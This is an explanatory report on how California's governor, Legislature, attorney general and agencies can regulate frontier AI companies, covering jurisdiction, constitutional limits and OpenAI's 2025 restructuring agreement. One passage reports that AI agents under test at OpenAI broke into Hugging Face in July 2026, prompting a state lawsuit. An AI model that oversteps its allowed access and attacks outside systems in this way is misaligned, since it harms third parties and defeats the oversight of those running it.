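# California's Power over Frontier AI Companies under Governor Gavin Newsom

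## Who makes AI policy in California?

California is home to most of the large American companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and it has passed more AI laws than any other US state. Power over those companies lies mainly with three elected offices. The Legislature writes the laws. The governor signs or vetoes them and runs most of the agencies that carry them out. The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, enforces them in court. As of December 2026, Democrats hold all three. Gavin Newsom, governor since 2019, leaves office on 4 January 2027, and Xavier Becerra succeeds him.

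### The companies

The state's AI laws reach well beyond the largest developers. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists measures on sexually explicit deepfakes, companion chatbots for children and toys that contain chatbots. The hardest fights, though, have been over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which California law defines by the computing power used to train them.

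Five companies matter most in those fights. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google, which makes Gemini, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are in the Silicon Valley towns of Mountain View and Menlo Park, respectively. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, set up its main office nearby in Palo Alto, though Musk has moved the headquarters of his companies Tesla and SpaceX to Texas.

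In the preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom wrote that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. He cited no source for the ranking, and if "private" means privately held, the count excludes Google and Meta, which are publicly traded.

### How a bill becomes law

The Legislature has two houses, an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40. A member introduces a bill in one house, and a rules committee assigns it to one or more policy committees, which hold hearings and decide whether to send it to the full house. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly and 21 to pass the Senate. A bill that requires money or takes effect immediately needs 54 and 27, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

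The second house then goes through the same steps. If it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. If the first house refuses, three senators and three Assembly members form a conference committee to agree on one text, according to a California State Senate flowchart. An ordinary law takes effect on 1 January after a waiting period of at least 90 days. SB 53, the frontier AI transparency law that Newsom signed in September 2025, therefore began to apply to companies in 2026.

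Under *California Constitution, Article IV, Section 10*, a bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it by returning it with his objections, or let it become law without his signature. A US president can sometimes block a bill by leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourns, but a California governor can block one only by returning it with his objections.

The governor normally has 12 days to decide on a bill, but about 30 for bills that reach him at the end of the year's session. In odd-numbered years, the 30 days start when the Legislature adjourns for its long recess. In even-numbered years, lawmakers must pass most bills before 1 September, and the governor has until 30 September to act on them. Newsom made his best-known AI decisions during these end-of-session periods. He vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September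 2025. On 30 September 2026, the deadline that year, he signed a batch of laws on AI in workplaces and health care and on screening orders for synthetic genes (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

During those weeks, the governor alone decides whether each late bill becomes law. A company that lost the vote in both houses can still try to persuade him to veto the bill.

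Lawmakers have 60 days to override a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each house (54 Assembly members and 27 senators). Democrats hold a supermajority, so they could override a governor of their own party without Republican votes, but they let the veto of SB 1047 stand. The governor can also reduce or delete individual spending items while approving the rest of a bill, which matters for any AI law that needs paid staff to run it.

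The Legislature works in two-year sessions, and a bill that has not passed by the end of a session dies. The last session ended on 30 November 2026. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli said that the new Legislature meets on 7 December for an organizing session of at most two hours, then recesses until 4 January, the day the new governor takes his oath.

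That gap has frustrated Newsom. A governor can call lawmakers into a special session on a subject he chooses, and in late November Newsom said he was ready to call one on AI and wildfire liability if legislative leaders were willing. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) quoted him as expecting the new administration to finish the job anyway, but "five, six months later". Micheli thought a December session unlikely, and the decision will probably fall to Becerra.

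### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the governor to the executive branch. Newsom signed orders on AI in September 2023, in March and May 2026, and twice in September 2026. At the start of December he was planning another.

An executive order cannot replace a statute. The Legislature enacts laws, appropriates money and levies taxes, while the governor executes and enforces the laws, according to *Improving Legislative Oversight of Emergency Authorities* (2025) from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser.

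Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, stays within the governor's powers. In it he set deadlines for state agencies to carry out existing AI laws. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to amend state law, for example to require a "kill switch", a means of shutting down a frontier model. He could order an agency to study a kill switch but could not order OpenAI to build one. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the idea had been in the bill he vetoed in 2024.

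Executive orders can still affect companies indirectly, because the state is a large customer. The March 2026 order concerns how agencies buy and use generative AI. The law firm Baker Botts, in *California publishes executive order on AI* (2026), judged the order unenforceable on its own but noted that it directs agencies to work on measures that will bind companies.

An executive order's other weakness is that it may not outlast the governor who issued it. Alex Alben, a lecturer at the UCLA School of Law, said in the Daily Bruin's *California's AI regulations could shift with November governor's race, experts say* (2026) that such orders have "limited reach and enforceability" and that the next administration can reverse them. From January 2027, Becerra can revoke Newsom's AI orders, including any deadlines they set for agencies. But if the duty behind a deadline comes from a statute, only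 the Legislature can repeal that duty.

Newsom has nonetheless continued to use executive orders. On 1 December he said his next order would let agencies start preparing for AI safety bills that lawmakers had drafted but not passed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He also used one of the two orders he signed in September to mock the White House. It declared that California would keep calling artificial intelligence "Artificial Intelligence", and he announced it with a jibe about "super intelligence".

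A governor who proclaims a state of emergency, however, may suspend regulatory statutes under the California Emergency Services Act of 1970, and courts have read the Act as also letting him temporarily make or amend statutes. The Legislative Analyst's Office counted 295 such proclamations between November 2003 and December 2024, of which 216 were for wildfires or storms. The Act also covers human-made disasters, so a governor might use it after a serious AI incident. Newsom's September 2026 order on AI safety rests on his ordinary powers. The Legislature can end any state of emergency by a resolution of both houses, without the governor's consent.

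### The attorney general

Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor, to at most two four-year terms, according to Ballotpedia's *Attorney General of California*. The governor cannot remove him. An AI executive with a friend in the governor's office therefore has no formal power over the attorney general, who can sue the company.

Rob Bonta has been attorney general since April 2021. Newsom appointed him to replace Becerra, who left to join President Biden's cabinet. Bonta won election in 2022 and again on 3 November 2026, when the Associated Press called the race on election night. NBC Palm Springs' *Rob Bonta Wins Attorney General Race; Raul Ruiz Reelected to Congress* (2026) put him at about 64% against 36% for the Republican, Michael Gates. The secretary of state is due to certify the final count by 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Filipino American Rob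 Bonta Wins California AG Race* (2026).

Newsom, the outgoing governor, appointed Bonta attorney general, and Becerra, the incoming governor, once held that office himself. These ties don't give either man the power to dismiss Bonta, who has stood for election twice since his appointment.

The attorney general's independence has a legal limit. *California Constitution, Article V, Section 13* makes the attorney general the chief law officer "subject to the powers and duties of the Governor". The leading case on that phrase is the California Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Deukmejian v. Brown* (1981), which arose from a law that gave state employees collective bargaining. On 30 January 1979, two deputies of Attorney General George Deukmejian advised the State Personnel Board on its options in a lawsuit over the law. Eight days later, Deukmejian sued Governor Jerry Brown and other officials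 to challenge the law.

The court threw out his petition by four votes to one. The narrower reason was that professional ethics bar a lawyer from advising clients and then suing them over the same dispute. That rule does not prevent a suit against an AI company, which is not the attorney general's client. The broader reason was that the constitution gives the governor the "supreme executive power" to determine where the public interest lies when the two officers disagree about the faithful execution of the laws. Justice Richardson, dissenting, accepted that the governor outranks the attorney general but called the attorney general an independent constitutional officer, "far more than a tail on the Governor's kite".

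The scope of the broader reason is debatable. SCOCAblog's *A Governor Probably Can Stop Capital Cases by Executive Order*, an article on a blog about the state's high court, applied it to the death penalty and concluded that a governor probably could order the attorney general to stop pursuing capital cases. By the same logic, a governor could try to order the attorney general to drop a case against an AI company. But the article reports no known attempt by a California governor to direct prosecutors to that degree, and it predicts that an unwilling attorney general would refuse and fight the order in court. A legal casebook, H2O's *People ex rel. Deukmejian v. Brown*, treats the 1981 decision as good law but calls actual practice in California "murky".

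A private request from the governor does not legally bind Attorney General Rob Bonta. A governor sympathetic to a company could at most issue a formal order, which opponents could challenge in court and voters could judge.

### The agencies

Three agencies do most of the administrative work on AI. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees state purchasing, technology and personnel, will credential independent verification organizations, the private bodies that are to assess AI systems under SB 813, a 2026 law. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which leads the state's disaster response, receives the serious safety incident reports that frontier developers must file under SB 53. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, writes and enforces consumer privacy rules, including rules on automated decisions.

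### One party, two governors

Democrats have run California's government for years and kept control in the 2026 election. The Los Angeles Times' *Becerra prepares to take helm as governor with few political debts* reported that Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor, conceded to Becerra and promised to work on breaking the Democratic supermajority in the Legislature in 2028. Republicans have too few seats to block most bills, so the disputes that decide AI policy are among Democrats. The clearest example is SB 1047, which the Democratic Legislature passed and Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed.

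Newsom could not run again in 2026 because the state limits governors to two terms, and he is widely expected to seek the presidency. After the November election, the veteran columnist Dan Walters called him "a very likely 2028 candidate for the White House" in The Signal. Walters wrote that Newsom had been close to the technology industry throughout his career and slow to accept tough AI rules, but had then issued a long report in favor of them. Walters took the report as a sign that Newsom would make the issue part of a presidential campaign. This is a columnist's interpretation of Newsom's motive, and the summer's AI security incidents, which Newsom cited in his September order, would also explain the change.

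Becerra, 68, is a former congressman, state attorney general and member of Biden's cabinet. He owes less to the party's usual power brokers than Newsom did when he first became governor. The California Federation of Labor Unions endorsed four of his rivals in the primary, and many other groups backed him only when he looked certain to win. He has said he will build on Newsom's AI report.

The table gives each office's powers and the AI action for which it is best known, as of December 2026.

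| Office | Who holds it | Main powers | Best-known AI action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Gavin Newsom; Xavier Becerra from 4 January 2027 | Signs or vetoes bills, directs agencies, calls special sessions | Veto of SB 1047 (2024) and signature of SB 53 (2025) |
| Legislature | Democratic supermajority | Writes laws, approves spending, can override a veto by two-thirds | Passage of SB 1047 and SB 53 |
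| Attorney general | Rob Bonta | Sues to enforce state law, supervises district attorneys, oversees charities | The agreement of October 2025 that set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring |
| Government Operations Agency | Part of the governor's administration | Oversees state purchasing, technology and personnel | Credentialing of AI verification organizations under SB 813 |
| Office of Emergency Services | Part of the governor's administration | Coordinates emergency response | Intake of safety-incident reports under SB 53 |
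| California Privacy Protection Agency | Its own appointed board | Writes and enforces privacy rules | Rules on automated decisions |

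## Why does a California headquarters give the state power over a company?

California has some powers over an AI company because the company's leadership, staff, records or charitable assets are in the state. It has others because the company offers its products to Californians. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, are subject to both kinds. A developer with no office in the state is subject only to the second kind, but that kind includes most of California's AI laws.

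### Suing a company at home

A court can hear a case only if it has authority over the defendant, known as personal jurisdiction. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits that authority, and California law lets the state's courts exercise it up to that limit. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014). Twenty-two residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker Daimler in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped security forces kidnap, torture and kill workers during the country's military dictatorship. None of this happened in California, but another Daimler subsidiary's sales of Mercedes cars there made up 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide sales.

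The Court threw out the suit. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, distinguished specific jurisdiction from general jurisdiction. Specific jurisdiction lets a court hear claims that arise from, or relate to, what a company did in the state. General jurisdiction lets a court hear any claim against the company, wherever the events took place, but only in a state where the company is "essentially at home". Except in rare cases, a corporation is at home only in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), which concerned access to federal courts, the Court had defined a company's principal place of business as the place where its top officers direct and control it.

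A San Francisco headquarters therefore lets anyone bring any claim against OpenAI or Anthropic in a California court, though a judge may decline a case that belongs more naturally elsewhere. Large sales in the state would not have that effect, so a developer could serve millions of Californians from Texas without being at home in California. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result in Daimler's case but objected that the majority's rule favors the biggest companies, because their business in one state counts for less the more they do in others.

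Jurisdiction does not settle which state's law applies. California courts presume that the state's statutes do not govern events entirely outside its borders, as the California Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). A headquarters helps the attorney general here too, because decisions executives make in San Francisco about training, testing and security are conduct inside California.

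A California headquarters matters most when harm occurs before a product goes on sale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta later sued OpenAI in San Francisco over that attack and others. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. If a Texas company had run the same tests in Texas, Bonta would have needed another link to California, such as damage to computers in the state or misleading statements to Californian customers.

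### Charities, staff and records

California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, the money and property that a nonprofit must use for its stated public purpose. This gives him a power over OpenAI that he does not have over Anthropic or xAI, which have no charitable parent. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is incorporated in Delaware but operates from California and files reports with the attorney general under the state's Supervision Act.

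In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers denied that it had diverted any. They declined to argue about the scope of Bonta's authority or whether California or Delaware law applied, writing that those questions were "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both states. OpenAI could therefore still raise them later. The OpenAI memorandum, the October 2025 agreement setting Bonta's conditions for the company's restructuring, also has a clause on relocation.

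Employment law depends on where people work. California's Labor Code bars employers from punishing workers who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to a supervisor. SB 53, the frontier AI transparency law, adds protections for certain employees who work on safety risks. The state also voids most noncompete agreements, so a researcher can leave to join a rival. A company that moved its executives to Austin but kept its researchers in San Francisco would still have to follow these rules for those researchers.

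A California headquarters also makes subpoenas, or legal demands for documents and testimony, easier to enforce. If a local company refuses, a California judge can order it to comply and punish it for disobeying. A company based elsewhere can more easily dispute the court's authority, and the state may need help from another state's courts to reach witnesses and records there.

Even a company based in California can be slow to comply with a state subpoena. Bonta announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September 2026, and a spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta later alleged in a complaint that OpenAI had handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

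### Powers that follow the product

California's market powers don't depend on where a company is headquartered. If a company offers a chatbot to Californians and the chatbot harms or misleads them, the claim arises from the company's business in the state, so specific jurisdiction is usually enough for a California court to hear it.

Many of the state's AI laws work the same way. AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train generative AI systems. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), it covers developers that provide these systems to Californians, free or for a fee. The law has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the UCL.

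OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries, while xAI sued to block the law. *xAI v. Bonta*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists xAI's claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, none of which depends on where the company has its headquarters.

Other states also claim power over companies based elsewhere. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, covers companies that do business in Texas, make products that Texans use, or develop or deploy AI there, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already have customers in Texas, so the law covers them whether or not they move there.

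### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have also read it as a limit on the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo the law firm wrote for an industry group, applies the doctrine to AI.

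A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can still strike down a law that treats everyone alike if it burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state. Opponents of state laws also used to argue that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) largely ruled out that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in stalls too small for them to turn around, even if the farm was in another state. Pork producers said that the law imposed California's rules on farms across the country. The Court upheld the law and held that a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is not automatically invalid because it affects other states, as the Congressional Research Service's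 *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains. The law professor David Rubenstein concludes in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) that the ruling removed what would have been a major constraint on state AI laws.

Like a frontier AI safety law, California's pork law regulates how companies make a product, wherever they make it, as a condition of selling it in the state.

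A developer's best remaining argument relies on the burden test. Developers train a model once and sell it everywhere, so a California rule on training becomes a national rule. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that some state proposals would impose costs on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their local benefits. *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, from the think tank R Street Institute, argues that AI affects interstate commerce far more than earlier technologies did.

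The votes in the pork case leave some room for that argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch did not have a majority for his view that courts should stop weighing local benefits against national costs in such cases. Four justices would have let the producers' claim proceed. A fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, thought the alleged burden was substantial but voted for California because she saw no way to weigh it against the moral benefit of treating pigs better. The benefits of preventing cyberattacks may be easier to measure, so a judge in an AI case might be more willing to weigh them against the burden, which could help or hurt California depending on the evidence.

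Defenders of state AI laws reply that companies can adapt their services to each state. The 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* contrasts two cases. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, from the early years of the web, a federal judge struck down a New York internet law because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a First Amendment case, the Supreme Court recognized how much the internet had changed. Companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* likewise argues that the validity of a state internet law should depend partly on whether services can reliably locate their users.

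This reply works well for rules on companion chatbots, which a company can limit to users in California. It is weaker for rules on training and testing, because a company does that work once for all its users. For those rules, California's stronger defense is the pork case, since the producers also complained that they would have to change how they raised animals nationwide. SB 53 is even easier to defend, because publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents cost little compared with training a frontier model.

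A California headquarters strengthens the state's case for regulating a company. California's frontier laws fall most heavily on companies based in the state, so a challenger would struggle to call them protectionist, and they mostly govern work done there. The state's case is weaker when the work happens elsewhere. *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Badger, 2025) argues that limits on extraterritorial laws have persisted since the pork ruling, in which the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions with no connection to the state. The ban on such laws also rests on other parts of the Constitution, including the Import-Export Clause, according to The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*. A California rule would therefore be most vulnerable if it covered a model that a Texas company trained in Texas and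 never offered to Californians.

### The internal affairs doctrine

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relations among its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever they work. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters commit them to a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people materially affected by the company's conduct. California cannot replace these duties with its own just because a company has its offices in San Francisco.

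A company could invoke the doctrine against a frontier AI law that reorganized its board, for example by creating a safety committee that could overrule the chief executive. California's best answer would be that the doctrine covers disputes inside a company, not its treatment of outsiders. Delaware corporations have to obey California's labor, pollution and fraud laws, and a law that protects the public from dangerous AI systems belongs in the same category. SB 53 requires companies to publish information and report incidents, and it leaves the division of power inside them largely unchanged.

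Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code applies some of the state's shareholder protections to companies incorporated elsewhere if most of their business and shareholders are in California. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply that section to a company incorporated in Delaware.

The question is harder for OpenAI's nonprofit parent, because the attorney general protects a charity's assets on behalf of the public. The 2025 petitioners argued that the internal affairs doctrine did not apply. OpenAI did not respond to that argument, and it reached its agreement with Bonta without a court ruling on the issue.

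### The First Amendment

The First Amendment is a greater threat to California's frontier AI laws because they rely heavily on making companies publish information. The government regulates speech when it compels a company to speak, and whether a court upholds the requirement often depends on how strictly the court reviews it.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards for judging laws that regulate speech. Strict scrutiny applies to most laws that dictate the content of speech, and few laws survive it. The milder *Central Hudson* test applies to laws on commercial speech, such as advertising, and requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, applies to laws requiring purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, and most of those laws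 survive.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's suit continued. He treated the training-data summaries it requires as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. He found it too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and warned that xAI might eventually win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision as of 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

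SB 53 may be more vulnerable than AB 2013, because describing risks involves judgment as well as fact. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks they posed to children, reasoning that it forced businesses to give opinions about harmful content. California's best reply is that developers write their own safety frameworks in their own words. The same court has suggested that a state could require social media companies to disclose their existing content policies.

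At least one free-speech group, the Knight First Amendment Institute, supports California against xAI in the AB 2013 case. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that states need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. xAI also claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. That argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

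A rule on how models behave would raise the separate question of whether software and its output are protected speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) predicts that courts will give model development or outputs some protection, but finds clear precedent for rules on what software does, as long as they do not target its message. Laws aimed at particular outputs carry more legal risk. On 2 October 2026, the Eighth Circuit, whose decisions do not bind California courts, temporarily halted Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images at xAI's request, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*.

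These protections are the same for a company in San Francisco as for one in Texas.

### What a move to Texas would change

xAI is the hardest of the three companies to place. Despite its Palo Alto office, OpenAI's lawyers described it in May 2025 as a Nevada corporation with its headquarters in Texas. OpenAI is a rival that was then in litigation with Musk, so its description is not a neutral one. Musk has since merged xAI into Texas-based SpaceX. If he and his top officers now run xAI from Texas, California courts cannot hear every claim against it.

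The table shows which powers California holds over each company as of December 2026. The last column assumes that the company's top officers move to Texas, but that it stays incorporated in the same state and keeps serving Californians.

| California's power | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | After a move to Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear any claim in its courts | Yes | Yes | Only if its officers run it from California | Lost for new suits |
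| Supervise charitable assets | Yes, through the nonprofit parent | No | No | Survives in part for OpenAI |
| Enforce employment and whistleblower law | Yes | Yes | Yes, for staff in California | Survives for staff who stay |
| Enforce subpoenas | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the company may have more room to resist | Survives, but harder to use |
| Sue over harm to Californians | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survives |
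| Apply AI laws such as AB 2013 and SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| Set directors' duties | No, Delaware does | No, Delaware does | No, Nevada did as of 2025 | No change |

Moving the headquarters would not end Bonta's suit against OpenAI, because courts generally decide jurisdiction based on the facts at the start of a case. The company could also still face later suits over its past conduct in San Francisco.

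California would therefore keep most of its power over the products that AI companies sell even if the companies moved, so leaving would bring them limited legal benefit. The state's power over what happens inside a company before it releases a product depends much more on location. If a developer moved its testing as well as its executives, California would find it harder to get evidence about a dangerous test, and to sue over it if it harmed no one in the state. OpenAI would remain tied to the state through its charitable assets and its 2025 agreement with Bonta. Anthropic has no such tie, so a full move would free it from more of California's power.

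## What did the attorney general win from OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI began as a charity, so Attorney General Rob Bonta could bargain with it over its corporate structure. In October 2025 the company recapitalized, making its business a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. Bonta agreed not to object, and OpenAI signed the memorandum in return. He won written guarantees that the nonprofit would stay in control and that its safety committee could halt the release of a model. He also won regular meetings with the company's leaders and advance notice of major changes, including a move out of California, but no veto over those changes.

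### Power over a Delaware charity

The Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code section 12580 onward) makes the attorney general responsible for ensuring that charities follow their founding documents and for protecting their assets. The Act also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI's Delaware parent.

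The attorney general can investigate a charity's transactions, demand its records and sue to stop it from misusing its property. A charity may own a profitable business, so Bonta had no grounds to object to ChatGPT making money. The risk was that the nonprofit would give up something valuable, such as its control of the business or its claim on future profits, without getting fair value for its public purpose. Bonta's office reminded OpenAI that its articles of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to that purpose.

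Bonta could not block the restructuring without suing and persuading a judge. California requires nonprofit hospitals and other health facilities to get the attorney general's consent before they sell to a for-profit buyer, but OpenAI's lawyers argued that this law did not apply to an AI company.

Even the threat of a lawsuit gave the attorney general leverage, because OpenAI was short of time. OpenAI's lawyers told him in May 2025 that recent investments depended on "near-term structure changes". Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter, reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had put in $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring stalled. A long court case could therefore have cost OpenAI billions even if it won.

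Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had similar power. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity. She also had an advantage because Delaware law governs the duties of OpenAI's directors. Either attorney general could have sued without the other, so OpenAI needed both to refrain from suing. A federal judge could also have stopped the restructuring, because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI to keep it a nonprofit.

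### From the first plan to the deal

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. It capped returns to investors and employees, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back after most of the staff threatened to quit. After that, Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote repeatedly to both attorneys general, arguing that OpenAI no longer operated like a nonprofit.

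In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control of its main business from the nonprofit to a for-profit company. Jennings opened her review on 9 October. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports that on 6 December Christopher Lamerdin, one of Bonta's deputies, wrote to ask how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. Six days later Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta to stop the plan, arguing that it would encourage startups to use a charity's tax breaks until they began to make money.

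In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request to block the restructuring immediately but offered a fast trial. She indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's early donations had created a charitable trust, a legally binding dedication of the money to a charitable purpose, as Fortune (2025) reported.

In April, more than 50 California organizations petitioned Bonta to halt the plan. They estimated OpenAI's charitable assets at up to $300 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. They wanted him to appraise the assets and give them to charities independent of OpenAI. Their model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

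On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control, the most important change it made during the review. Its business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would appoint the directors. Jennings's office credited the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers also mentioned the talks with both offices, along with advice from civic leaders, so both sides agree the attorneys general had some part in the decision.

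Ten days later, two of OpenAI's outside lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, answered the petition in a letter to Bonta. They denied that OpenAI was converting to a for-profit. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable assets were mainly its shares in the for-profit business, and that the nonprofit had received those shares in 2019 at a value set by an independent appraisal. They dismissed the legal precedents the petitioners cited, which involved fraudulent telemarketers and charities that handed assets to their own members.

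The denial was accurate about the new plan but unfair to the petitioners, who had written in April about the old one. The letter also conceded that the new company's directors would have the usual balancing duty of a Delaware public benefit corporation. Under the old operating agreement, the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Obsolete pointed out that the power to fire directors does not change their legal duties while they serve. SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" from its perspective.

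Safety then became part of the negotiation. In September, after reports linked chatbot conversations to suicides, Bonta and Jennings met with OpenAI and wrote to its board. They reminded the directors that the recapitalization was "subject to review" and urged them to give safety more weight, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta said later that month that a talk with Altman had "encouraged" him. OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. It signed the memorandum with California on 27 October, and Jennings announced her own decision not to object the next day.

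### What OpenAI agreed to

In paragraph 1 of the memorandum (California Department of Justice, 2025), OpenAI agrees to keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and to base the new company there too. This is subject to the nonprofit board's "ability to advance the mission" and to both boards' duties under Delaware law, so OpenAI could leave if its directors concluded that leaving would serve the mission better. Bonta described this more firmly in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), as a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California".

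Paragraphs 2 and 7 deal with control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about 26% of the company but controls it through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation's board can still choose to give up the Class N shares.

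Paragraph 8 partly addresses the objection about directors' duties. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. Not for Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, had suggested that the certificate put the mission above profit in all decisions. Directors must still balance the mission against shareholders' interests in other decisions, such as pricing or spending on research for the public good.

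The memorandum does not define a safety issue. A decision to release a model before a rival does could be about safety, revenue or both, and the directors would be the first to decide which rule applied.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board that reviews safety in both the development and the release of models. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions, and OpenAI must send the attorney general a copy of the contract. The committee can require extra safeguards or stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings as an observer. The first chair under the memorandum was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon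 University.

Most of these powers already existed. The Foundation's board had set out the committee's authority in September 2024, a year before the deal, and under paragraph 11 the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. Bonta won the right to advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so OpenAI can no longer quietly weaken it. He did not win a promise that the committee would use its powers, or a right to see its decisions.

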